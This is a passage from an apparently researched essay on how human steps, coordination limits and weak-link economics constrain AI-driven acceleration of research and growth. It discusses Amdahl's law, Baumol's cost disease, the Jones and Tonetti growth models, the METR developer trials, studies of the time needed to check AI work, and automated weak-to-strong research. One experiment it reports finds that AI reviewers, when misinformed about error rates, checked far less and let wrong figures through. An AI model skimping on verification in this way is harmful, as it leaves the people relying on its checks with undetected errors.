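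Cunningham's proposal puts less burden on people. An AI would revise its draft in response to the predicted comments and send it out only when real comments would be most informative. If this reduced the ten rounds to three, the project would take 33 days and people would have fewer questions to answer. Liang's simulations suggest how much effort good predictions could save. A person spends 1.05 units of effort per decision when the simulated AI can infer none of their intentions, 0.15 when it can infer 90%, and 0.06 when it can infer 99%. Most of that 0.06 goes into checking.

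Predicted comments can't replace a reviewer who notices something unexpected, especially if the AI predicting the comments is a copy of the one that wrote the draft and overlooks the same problems. Even a correct prediction can't replace an approval. The engineering firm could order materials expecting the council to approve its flood plan, but it couldn't start building until it had the approval.

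### How many researchers can work at once

Even research with no human steps may be able to use only a limited number of workers at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, begins by contrasting making goods with making discoveries. A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods by doing everything twice. But a second copy of the same discovery is worth almost nothing, so extra researchers help only if they can do different useful things at the same time and then combine their results.

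Standard economic models allow for some duplicated effort, but they assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. Trammell, an economist at Epoch, finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

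Trammell describes two limits for AI research in particular. Experiments consist partly of computations that must run in sequence, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't make each one shorter. AI researchers also have to coordinate, by making plans that don't overlap and learning from one another's results. They can't avoid this by trying everything at once, because a model with ten trillion parameters has too many possible settings to store, even if each parameter could take only two values.

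Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the usual models, meaning the tools and methods that let many researchers divide up their work and put it back together. An accurate simulator of the robot factory would count, because engineers could use it to test many changes at the same time. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents would count too. Progress then depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for using them in parallel. What happens after AI automates research depends on how fast this technology improves:

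- If it improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, the standard models hold. Where they predict explosive growth, it still happens.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, growth is still explosive but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but progress does not keep accelerating.

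Trammell thinks that researchers have so far usually been scarcer than ways to use them. If so, history provides little evidence about where the ceiling is.

AI instances may be easier to coordinate than people. New instances can start with the knowledge and context of existing ones, without years of education, and all of them can share code and experimental logs directly. They presumably won't leave to found a competitor. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. But AI instances are currently much less varied than people, and a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Trammell expects developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, because neural networks are easier to change than brains.

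Trammell suggests measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a small, similar experiment in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, but fixed the total cost instead of the time. On three of four tasks, four agents working separately did better than a single agent with the same budget. For example, they scored 21% higher on a programming contest problem. They did no better on the fourth task, training a small language model.

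Both the single agent and the group of four eventually made little further progress. In the second half of the budget, the group's score on the contest problem rose by only 1.2%. The agents seemed to be held back by their own history, making smaller and smaller changes as it grew longer. Tan and colleagues then let four agents see one another's solutions, and three times during the run erased everything except the best solution so far. This team scored 14% higher on the contest problem than the four separate agents. At least part of the limit therefore came from how the agents worked, which people or AI systems can improve.

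Other experiments suggest that how agents are organised matters. In *AIRA_2* (2026), agents that used eight processors to write separate solutions from scratch improved quickly, but levelled off at the same point as an agent with one processor. Agents that built on one another's solutions got further. In *AReaL-RSI*, by Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), groups of agents optimised programs for graphics chips. When the agents shared findings and had specialised roles, their programs ran in 1.9% to 27.5% less time than those of agents working independently. Teams can still converge on one idea. In *Athanor* (2026), agents spent days training a model and all settled on the same training data.

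Parallel work can help with physical experiments too. *ENPIRE* (2026) describes a system in which each AI agent controls its own robot and copies successful methods from the others. Adding more agent-robot pairs greatly reduced the time needed to find a reliable method. The system reset the robots and checked the results automatically, so the agents didn't have to wait for a person between trials.

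### Parallel labour in Forethought's model

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, offer a forecast that includes a penalty for parallel work but no ceiling. Writing for the research organisation Forethought, they consider AI that improves its own software while the supply of chips stays fixed. They imagine that an AI company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI copies, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person. One of their methods for estimating the resulting speedup is a simple formula, in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

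speed^α × copies^(α × λ)

Here α is the importance of thinking compared with computing power for experiments, and λ reflects the effort that parallel researchers waste by duplicating one another's work. Davidson and Houlden set α at 0.5 and λ at 0.6. Thinking 30 times as fast then makes progress 5.5 times faster, while 30 times as many copies make it only 2.8 times faster. Together, the two changes make progress about 15 times faster. Extra speed helps more than extra copies because a single fast researcher doesn't duplicate work.

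Multiplying α by λ gives an exponent of 0.3 for the number of copies, so each doubling speeds up progress by about 23%. Davidson and Houlden know of no good evidence for λ, and let the combined exponent range from 0.15 to 0.6. Over that range, 30 times as many copies would make progress between 1.7 and 7.7 times faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an exponent of 0.75 for the number of researchers, in a formula with no separate term for computing power. With that exponent, a 30-fold increase would make progress almost 13 times faster at first.

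The exponent stays the same however many copies there are, an assumption Trammell rejects. Suppose, for example, that current methods could use at most 100 times as many researchers as today.

| Increase in the number of copies | Rate of progress with an exponent of 0.3 | Same, if research can use only a 100-fold increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 times | 2.8 times faster | 2.8 times faster |
| 1,000 times | 7.9 times faster | 4.0 times faster |
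| 1,000,000 times | 63 times faster | 4.0 times faster |

In this illustration, the ceiling makes no difference for the first 30 copies but a large difference as more are added. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions a less abrupt possibility, which it credits to Trammell. Researchers might take on the most easily divided tasks first, so the remaining work would become increasingly hard to divide. The exponent would then fall gradually as the number of researchers grew.

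A ceiling or a falling exponent would not limit the gains from faster or more capable AI researchers in the same way. Trammell acknowledges that AI instances could develop better judgement about research much more quickly than people do. The ceiling is therefore a stronger objection to forecasts that rely on huge numbers of AI researchers than to forecasts that rely on better ones.

Davidson and Houlden also assume that the work no longer has to wait for people to understand new developments, make sure that the AI is safe or assess legal risks. If such human steps took a tenth of the original time and still took as long as before, speeding up everything else 15-fold would make the whole process only about six times faster.

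## Baumol's cost disease and economic models with weak links

Amdahl's law describes a fixed list of steps with a fixed amount of work in each. In a whole economy, people can change jobs when some work gets faster, and buyers can switch to whatever has become cheap. William Baumol's 1967 paper dealt mainly with workers changing jobs, and later economists added buyers changing what they buy. Their models cover how much an economy produces per year, not how soon any single project finishes.

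### Baumol's two sectors

Baumol divided the economy into two sectors that use only labour. In the progressive sector, output per worker rises every year, while in the stagnant sector it stays the same. Suppose 50 of a town's 100 workers print textbooks and the other 50 teach. Each printer makes 100 textbooks a year and each teacher teaches 100 students, so 5,000 students get a course and a textbook. Output per printer then doubles every ten years, but a teacher still teaches 100 students.

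1. Teachers' wages have to keep up with printers' wages, because otherwise teachers would leave to print textbooks. If printers' pay doubles along with their output, so does teachers' pay.
2. A textbook costs the same to make as before, since a printer earns twice as much and prints twice as many. Teaching a student costs twice as much. This is the cost disease.
3. Every student still needs exactly one textbook, so the two outputs keep their proportion. The town needs fewer printers per student, and the spare printers become teachers.
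4. Once nearly everyone teaches, better printing adds very little. The town's growth falls towards the growth in output per teacher, which is zero.

| Year | Printers | Teachers | Students per year | Growth over the last ten years | Cost of teaching one student, in textbooks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 5,000 | | 1 |
| 10 | 33 | 67 | 6,667 | 33% | 2 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 8,000 | 20% | 4 |
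| 30 | 11 | 89 | 8,889 | 11% | 8 |
| 40 | 6 | 94 | 9,412 | 6% | 16 |
| 50 | 3 | 97 | 9,697 | 3% | 32 |

The town can never teach more than 10,000 students a year, twice as many as at the start. Amdahl's law gives the same limit for a process with a serial fraction of 50%, and it also gives the correct increase in output for each printing speed. In year 20, for example, printing is four times as fast as at the start and output is 1.6 times as high.

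But the town's students don't finish any sooner. A course that took a year at the start still takes a year after five decades, and the town serves more students only because more people teach at the same time. An activity can also hold down growth without delaying anything. Haircuts take about as long as they did a century ago, but research projects don't have to wait for them. So evidence of the cost disease doesn't show that a particular project has a slow human step on its critical path.

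Labour moves to the stagnant sector in this example because each student needs exactly one textbook. If the town instead always spent half its income on textbooks and half on teaching, 50 people would keep printing and 50 would keep teaching. The town would still teach 5,000 courses, but its output of textbooks would keep doubling. Which case is closer to reality depends on how well one good can substitute for another.

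### The elasticity of substitution

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If teaching becomes 1% more expensive relative to textbooks, people buy σ% more textbooks relative to teaching. When σ is 0, they buy the two in a fixed proportion whatever the prices. When σ is 1, they always spend the same share of their income on each. When σ is below 1, the two are complements, and people spend a smaller share on whichever gets cheaper, while above 1 they spend a larger share on it.

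The same number can describe the tasks in a job. Suppose that a team spends a share β of its time on tasks that AI can speed up, and that each unit of any task takes one unit of time at first. If σ is the same throughout, the time needed for one unit of the team's total output is a kind of average of the times *p*₁ and *p*₂ that the two groups of tasks take:

*h* = [β × *p*₁^(1−σ) + (1 − β) × *p*₂^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ))

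At the start, *p*₁, *p*₂ and *h* are all 1. AI then multiplies output per hour by *g* on the first group, which cuts *p*₁ to 1/*g*, and leaves *p*₂ at 1. Dividing the old *h* by the new one gives the uplift, the factor by which the team's total output per hour rises:

*U* = [β × *g*^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

With σ = 0, this is 1 / (β/*g* + 1 − β), which is Amdahl's law. With σ between 0 and 1, there is still a ceiling, but a higher one:

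maximum *U* = (1 / (1 − β))^(1/(1−σ))

At σ = 1 the exponent involves division by zero, but as σ approaches 1 the uplift tends to *g*^β, which grows without limit as *g* increases. The table shows the uplift when AI speeds up half of the team's work.

| σ | Uplift if AI makes half the work 10 times faster | Uplift if AI makes it 100 times faster | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
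| 0.3 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 2 | 5.5 | 50.5 | None |

Whether σ is 0 or 0.5 hardly matters at a tenfold gain, but it matters a good deal at a hundredfold gain. The ceiling can also be far above the actual increase in output. With σ at 0.8, the ceiling is 32-fold, but a hundredfold gain on half the work raises total output only sixfold.

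The formula assumes that people move the time they save to wherever it is most useful. With σ = 0.5 and a hundredfold gain, the team cuts the share of its time spent on the accelerated tasks from 50% to 9%. It then produces 18 times as much on those tasks and 1.8 times as much on the others, so total output is 3.3 times as high. If σ were 1, the team would still spend half its time on the accelerated tasks. A falling share of time or money therefore suggests that σ is below 1.

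For human steps, σ depends on why the step needs a person. No amount of drafting makes up for a missing council approval, so σ is zero and Amdahl's law applies unchanged. σ is above zero for steps that need judgement, since engineers, for example, can read code less closely if they run many more automatic tests on it. σ probably also rises over time, as people find ways to manage with less of whatever is scarce.

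### Steady growth with almost everything automated

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), brought Baumol's argument into the economics of AI. They treat AI as the latest stage of automation that began at least 200 years ago. In their model, the economy combines many goods with an elasticity of substitution below 1. Workers make each good until someone automates it, and then machines do. They call this a "weak link" production function because the scarcest goods limit total output. Growth may then depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

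In this model, when firms automate more goods, a larger share of income goes to the owners of machines. But as machines multiply, the goods they make get cheaper and people buy only a little more of them, so that share falls.

The two effects can balance, as in an example from Aghion and colleagues where firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. The economy then grows at a steady exponential rate while the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero. About a third of total income ends up going to the owners of the machines, and workers still earn the other two-thirds because the few tasks they do are essential and expensive.

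Growth can continue partly because the ceiling on the uplift is fixed only for a given β, and automating another task raises β. With σ at 0.3, the ceiling is 2.7 when machines do half the original work, 27 when they do 90%, and about 720 when they do 99%. If firms automate 2% of the remaining tasks every year, the ceiling rises by about 2.9% a year. So an economy can become hundreds of times richer while always being limited by human work, provided that human work covers fewer and fewer tasks.

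Research can have weak links too. Even if AI automates the production of new ideas, research steps that are hard to improve can prevent explosive growth. Aghion and colleagues also describe a case in which AI slows growth or ends it. In that case, innovation still needs human researchers for some steps, but AI makes it easier for rivals to take over an inventor's business, so people may stop doing those steps because the reward is too small.

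### A hundred million times more transistors

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, has since made the argument for a wider audience in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026). He points out that desktop computers have 100 million times more transistors than were available in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but an economist still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones finished the essay before Anthropic contacted him about a job, and has been on leave from Stanford as a paid Anthropic employee since June 30, 2026.

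The comparison doesn't establish that σ is below 1, because computing's small share of the economy is enough to explain a small effect on output. If computing made up 3% of the economy and σ were exactly 1, a gain of 100 million times in computing would raise total output by a factor of only 1.7.

The change in that share over time is better evidence. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that the share of US business income going to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%. Computing power grew enormously over the same period. The share would have stayed constant if σ were 1, and should have risen if σ were above 1. The data were published in 2024, so they include little of the spending on generative AI.

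Jones uses a simple example with two tasks, one easy to automate and one hard, and σ at 0.5. Software accounts for about 2% of US output. If firms suddenly had infinite amounts of it, Jones calculates, the country would be just 2% richer. The general formula in Jones and Tonetti, for tasks that account for a share *s* of total spending, is

gain = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

For *s* = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, this formula gives a gain of 2, whereas the uplift formula gives 4. The results differ because Jones and Tonetti assume that everyone stays in their old job. In the uplift formula, the people whose work AI has taken over move to the remaining tasks, which then get twice as much labour. With σ = 0, the Jones and Tonetti formula gives no gain, so the whole speedup in Amdahl's law comes from reusing the time that the faster steps no longer need.

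Jones and Tonetti's most striking result depends heavily on whether displaced workers can move to other tasks. Labour receives about two-thirds of US income, and they suppose that half of that pays for cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer. With σ at 0.3, output would rise by less than a fifth if AI did all of this work infinitely well and the displaced workers did not take on other tasks. If they could do the rest of labour's tasks as well as the people already doing them, the gain would be almost 50%. Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes time, so the low figure seems more realistic for the first few years and the high one for later.

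Jobs are also bundles of tasks. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, but Jones notes that there are now more radiologists and that they earn more. Radiologists do more than read scans, and faster reading makes their other work more valuable. Jones thinks that automating 75% of a job's tasks can raise wages but that automating all of them lowers wages, and expects the latter for Uber drivers.

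### How much past growth came from automating more tasks

Jones and Tonetti try to measure what earlier models only assumed. They use US data from 1950 to 2023 for private business as a whole, and shorter series for most of the individual industries they cover. Their estimates have shifted between versions of the paper, the latest of which is from November 2026. In the March version, they warned that "the numbers may change".

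In Jones and Tonetti's model, either a person or a machine can do any task, and firms choose the cheaper. No statistical office counts automated tasks, so they asked OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, to list tasks that each industry has always needed and to judge how far firms had automated each one in each decade. By this count, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti also assume that the tasks firms automate next tend to have higher labour costs than the average remaining task.

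With these inputs, Jones and Tonetti can separate the progress of machines from the progress of people. In private business, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. In the computer industry, the gap was at least 9.5 points. Apart from gains due to better education, people hardly improved. Jones and Tonetti guess that a college graduate today is not much better than one from 1950 at writing an essay without a computer.

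In this model, automating a task brings no immediate gain, because firms switch when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker. The gain comes afterwards, as productivity at the task grows at the machine's rate of improvement.

Jones and Tonetti then calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but firms had never used them for additional tasks. At least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that more workers and capital don't explain, would have disappeared. Machines would have become extremely good at a third of the tasks, but the other two-thirds would have limited overall output. If firms had instead stopped using machines for additional tasks in 1987, productivity growth would have been at least 57% lower in motor manufacturing and at least 50% lower in retail trade.

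These results support a version of the argument from human steps in which making machines better at what they already do brings small gains, and most growth comes from automating more tasks. On this view, an AI that became a thousand times better at coding would matter less than one that could also handle procurement and customer complaints adequately.

The choice of σ = 0.3 has reasonable support. One review of many studies finds an average elasticity of 0.3 between capital and labour, while two recent papers estimate 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper limits for σ, because firms in the data could also respond to high wages by automating more tasks, which makes machines and workers look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. With σ at 0.1, the lost growth since 1950 would still be at least 57%.

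The estimates depend much more on the AI tool's judgements about automation. If firms had automated tasks at half the rate the tool reported, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business would drop from 3.6 points to 0.1. For software it would be below zero. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to measure the uncertainty, but repetition would not correct a bias that occurs in every run.

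### Two simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add the production of ideas to their model. Ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, output rises, and some of the extra output pays for more research. They project this loop forward under two scenarios. In one, AI continues the past trend of automation in private business. In the other, machines in the whole economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

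| | AI continues past automation | Whole economy resembles the computer industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines' yearly improvement minus people's | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite around 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

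Infinite income is impossible. The equations produce it because they contain nothing to stop the feedback once machines do everything, so in reality limits such as land or energy would have to take over. In slides that Jones presented in May 2026, growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the faster case, which suggests how uncertain such numbers are. The faster case also starts at about twice the rate at which US income per person has grown for 150 years, so it assumes part of the acceleration it is meant to explore.

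In both cases, Jones and Tonetti also vary what happens to the last human tasks. If a few percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, as in Baumol's result. Jones and Tonetti set that rate at 0.5% a year. If machines can eventually do every task, growth explodes. But in the case where AI continues the historical pattern of automation, the two growth paths are almost identical for the next 75 years. Over that period, growth depends much more on how fast the number of tasks that need people shrinks than on whether it ever reaches zero.

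A single number, Φ, shows whether the feedback is strong enough for growth to explode while the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero. It is roughly

Φ ≈ (ℓ + *x* / (1 − σ)) / *G*

where ℓ is the yearly improvement of people at their tasks, *x* is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that firms automate each year, and *G* is the growth of total output. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. With ℓ at 0.5%, *G* at 3% and σ at 0.3, an automation rate of 1.7% makes Φ almost exactly 1, and a rate of 4% makes it about 2.

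The slower future is therefore close to the dividing line. Setting σ to 0.5 raises Φ from about 1 to 1.3, so growth would eventually explode even if AI only continued the past trend of automation. Setting it to 0.1 lowers Φ to 0.8. Published estimates of the elasticity run from 0.3 to 0.7, so the historical data aren't enough to determine whether weak links prevent an explosion or only postpone it. Their slowing effect is more robust, since the explosion takes around 40 years even with Φ at about 2.

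Bottlenecks don't rule out explosive growth in other models either. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model with a network of connected innovations, in which growth can still become infinite if automation advances fast enough. An earlier review, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), objected that people who cite bottlenecks rarely say how much growth they would allow. Jones and Tonetti do give an estimate, but it depends on σ and on a rate of automation that AI itself may change.

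### Whether AI resembles earlier machines

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Dominic Coey makes this the main criticism of the January version of the paper. Coey accepts the model as a way of measuring past growth, but argues that nothing in it is specific to AI, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks the last few years have changed the outlook.

One of Coey's objections is that the model assumes a new idea improves machines by the same percentage at every task, when in reality companies have strong reasons to work on whatever is holding them back. Jones also says that weak links earn high returns. The objection is fair, but companies had the same reasons in 1960, so the historical rate of automation already reflects much of this effort. The objection is stronger if AI makes the effort more successful than it used to be, for example by designing robots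 for jobs that earlier engineers couldn't automate.

Coey also notes that the model has only one kind of idea, so improvements to a tractor and to an AI that does research add to the same stock. The model therefore can't represent an AI that mainly speeds up the development of better AI, the loop that people who expect very fast change usually have in mind. Two other parameters describe how research effort turns into ideas and how much existing ideas help with finding new ones. Jones and Tonetti take their values from earlier studies, but AI might improve both by searching the literature better and choosing better experiments.

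Coey also suggests adding AI to the model as a new kind of labour. These digital workers could do tasks alongside people and machines, and their number would grow with investment in AI. The slow growth of human labour is the main drag in the model. That drag would disappear if digital workers could do nearly everything people do.

In the model's own terms, this amounts to a very high rate of automation. And once machines do all the essential tasks, it no longer matters for the human bottleneck whether σ is 0.2 or 0.5, because there are no human weak links left. The elasticity would then only determine how much other shortages, such as energy, held back output. So the disagreement is mostly about dates. Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that will probably still need people a few decades from now:

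- sitting up at night with a confused dementia patient
- replacing the wiring when a building is renovated
- looking after a kindergarten class
- working out a sensitive deal between companies
- competing as a professional athlete

These need people for different reasons. A sufficiently dexterous robot could do the rewiring. Robots could play sports too, but spectators might not care to watch, because they pay partly to see human athletes. The patient and the kindergarten fall somewhere in between. If cheap general-purpose robots arrived by 2030, some items would therefore drop off the list much sooner than others, and those that remained could still take up a growing share of spending.

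Coey's last objection is that people and machines often do a task together. In the model, either a person or a machine does each task, so a better machine never makes a person faster at a human task. But a negotiator who uses AI to prepare may close a deal in half the time. That would weaken the premise that human steps don't speed up as AI improves, even if a person still did those steps. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building them into a model.

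### Growth in the next 15 years

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) say they think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years, and that 4% to 5% is much more reasonable. They hold this view even though they think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening and that standard growth theory allows the economy to double every year. They have bet that US output per person won't grow by 15% or more in any year through 2033.

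As part of their argument, they suggest first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years and then working out the growth rate, because people who start with the growth rate underestimate what it implies. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year, which would already be remarkable. Growth of 16.6% a year would make it ten times as large in the same time.

Moll and Imas also list what would have to be true for double-digit growth, including automation across the whole economy and AI that speeds up research explosively. People would also have to keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates. If they instead shifted their money to messy jobs, scarce physical inputs or services where they value the human contact, Baumol's problem would return in a different form. Jones and Tonetti's faster case reaches nearly 10% growth by 2040, which is close to the limit of what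 Moll and Imas think possible.

Total output can grow modestly even while some industries change dramatically, because statisticians weight each industry's growth by its share of spending. If an industry with 2% of spending raises its output by half in a year, it adds one percentage point to the economy's growth. If its products then become so cheap that its share falls to 1%, another increase of a half adds only half a point. Moll and Imas add that measured output may also miss some of AI's benefits.

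For the same reason, total output is a poor measure of what AI can do in any one field. A country whose economy grew by 3% a year could have AI that designed software, or broke into it, thousands of times faster than people. Jones warns that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while speeding up some of its risks.

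## Experiments and simulated work with a human step kept or removed

Jones and Tonetti used seven decades of data on earlier machines to estimate how much human steps limit speedup. A more direct approach is to time people working with and without AI, or to give AI agents a whole project and see which steps still need people.

### Experienced developers in early 2025

METR ran the best-known experiment of this kind from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers submitted 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to save time, and Liang reports that they still believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. But according to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), which is a speedup of 0.84.

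Under Amdahl's law, speeding up some steps can't slow down the whole task, so AI must also have added steps or lengthened existing ones. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2026) attributes the slowdown to the time developers spent prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. Liang similarly argues that the AI could not predict what these developers wanted in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, so specifying and checking the work took more time than the AI saved.

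In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) reanalysed the data and found a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on how the tasks are averaged. AI may have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. The range is so wide because the developers did each task only once, either with or without AI, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way.

Participants in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) also misjudged AI's help, expecting simple tasks to take 43 seconds with AI when they took 86. On the easiest versions, people with AI took 70 seconds and people without it took 60, mainly because using a chat window takes time.

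METR's trial used AI tools from early 2025, which are long out of date, so the 19% slowdown it measured is weak evidence of what AI can do today. The trial is still good evidence that AI can slow people down without their noticing.

### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and over 800 tasks. For the returning developers, tasks took 18% less time with AI, a speedup of 1.2, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. AI may have made no difference in either group, since both intervals include zero.

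METR considers these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours without AI but two hours with it. Another finished none of the tasks on which METR didn't allow AI.

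Withholding a single task from a trial can change the result a lot. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take four hours each by hand and 4% less time with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. If the developer submits only the first nine, the measured time saving is 4%, whereas the saving across all ten is 35%.

The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back important or daunting tasks to avoid having to do them without AI.

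METR thinks its new estimates are probably too low, but can't say by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) puts the overall speedup in the data at 6%. The estimate rises to 20% after adjusting for the tasks and developers missing from the data, using assumptions chosen to favour AI.

Some developers also found it hard to report how long a task had taken, because they often worked on something else while an AI agent was running. A task might take two hours from start to finish but only 20 minutes of the developer's attention. Timing one task at a time misses the extra throughput from running several agents at once.

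One of METR's ideas for future trials is to give developers fixed tasks. This would stop them from holding back the tasks that AI helps with most, but the work would be less like what they normally do.

### How long people take to check AI's work

Few experiments time people who only have to check what an AI wrote. In one of the better ones, run at Kyoto University Hospital in early 2025, 17 eye doctors each wrote a discharge summary and a referral for six invented patients (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*). Eight of the doctors, chosen at random, checked and edited AI drafts, and the other nine started from templates.

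Doctors took about seven minutes to write a discharge summary by hand, and about one minute less with an AI draft. A referral took about three minutes by hand, and almost one minute more with a draft. Neither difference was statistically significant. This may be because a short document leaves little writing time to save, while the doctor still has to compare the draft with the patient's record. Experts rated the checked drafts higher in most respects than the documents that doctors wrote themselves.

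The trial was small, and the department had co-developed the software it tested. The AI was Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small model chosen for quick responses. A current model would make fewer errors, but the doctor would still have to look for them.

AI can also shorten a delay without reducing the work. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* compares emergency department notes that clinicians wrote with and without AI drafts. Among 164 clinicians who did both, median editing time was about the same, at 19.2 minutes with AI and 18.4 without. But notes with AI drafts were ready 3.4 hours earlier, because clinicians started on them sooner. The study didn't randomly assign AI use, so other differences may have contributed.

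People seem to check more when they distrust the AI. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants looked for information in videos. By the third round, a helpful AI cut the time taken by 15% on short videos and 37% on long ones. An AI that gave misleading answers cut it by 24% on long videos but made people 1.5% slower on short ones, possibly because some had become suspicious and were checking its answers.

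Lijo offers a model of how much checking is worthwhile. A draft contains an error with probability *q*. Finding an error takes κ minutes on average and fixing it takes *R* minutes, while an error that slips through costs *c* minutes later. A worker who knows *q* and wants to minimise the total expected time should check for

*V* = κ × ln(*q* / *q*†), where *q*† = κ / (*c* − *R*)

If *q* is below *q*†, checking takes more time than it saves and the worker should skip it. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, *R* is 10 and *c* is 600, so *q*† is about 0.85%. The worker should then check for 12 minutes if 10% of drafts contain an error, but for less than a minute if only 1% do.

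In this model, the human step gets shorter as AI improves, so premise 4 of the argument from human steps fails. But the worker checks less as the AI gets better, so the finished work doesn't get more accurate until the AI's error rate falls below 0.85%. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

Lijo tested parts of the model on AI reviewers, which might behave differently from people, by having them check AI-written briefs against company filings. The reviewers checked more when Lijo told them the error rate was higher, but they switched abruptly between checking almost nothing and almost everything, though the model predicts a gradual change. When Lijo told a reviewer that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the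 briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate.

### A model of workers who trust AI too much

Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, also study misplaced trust, but with a mathematical model and no data of their own. In the model, a worker spends a fixed time *t*₀ setting up each project, the AI attempts it, and the worker then spends a time *t* reviewing and correcting the result. The number of successful projects per unit of time is

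(1 − e^(−α*s* − *t*)) / (*t* + *t*₀)

where *s* is the scale of the AI and α is how well scale translates into success at this kind of task. One unit of time is enough for the worker to rescue about 63% of the projects in which the AI failed.

Suppose setting up a project also takes one unit of time. With an AI that never succeeds, the worker does best by spending 1.15 units on each review, and completes 0.32 successful projects per unit of time. With a perfect AI, the worker doesn't need to review anything and completes one project per unit of time. This is only about three times the output, because the worker still has to set up every project.

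An imperfect AI can lower a worker's output if the worker overrates it. In the same example, a worker who thinks the AI succeeds half the time should stop reviewing. If it really succeeds only 20% of the time, that worker completes 37% fewer successful projects than with no AI.

The threshold for giving up review is so low because, when a project fails in the model, the worker loses only the time spent on it. If failures also did damage, as in Lijo's model, the worker would have reason to keep reviewing the work of a much better AI.

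Heavy use of AI may also make people worse at checking. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people who programmed with AI agents solved the first task more accurately than people who worked without them, but scored substantially lower on questions about their own code. They did not do much better when they had to extend that code without an agent.

### AI agents on an open research problem

An Anthropic project from April 2026 removed people from most of the research process. The research was on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong AI model with only a weaker one as its teacher. Researchers study this because people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than they are.

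Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

score = (*P* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

Here *W* is the weak model's performance, *C* is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers, and *P* is the strong model's performance after training by the weak model. If *W* were 60% and *C* were 80%, *P* would be 64.6% at a score of 0.23 and 79.4% at a score of 0.97.

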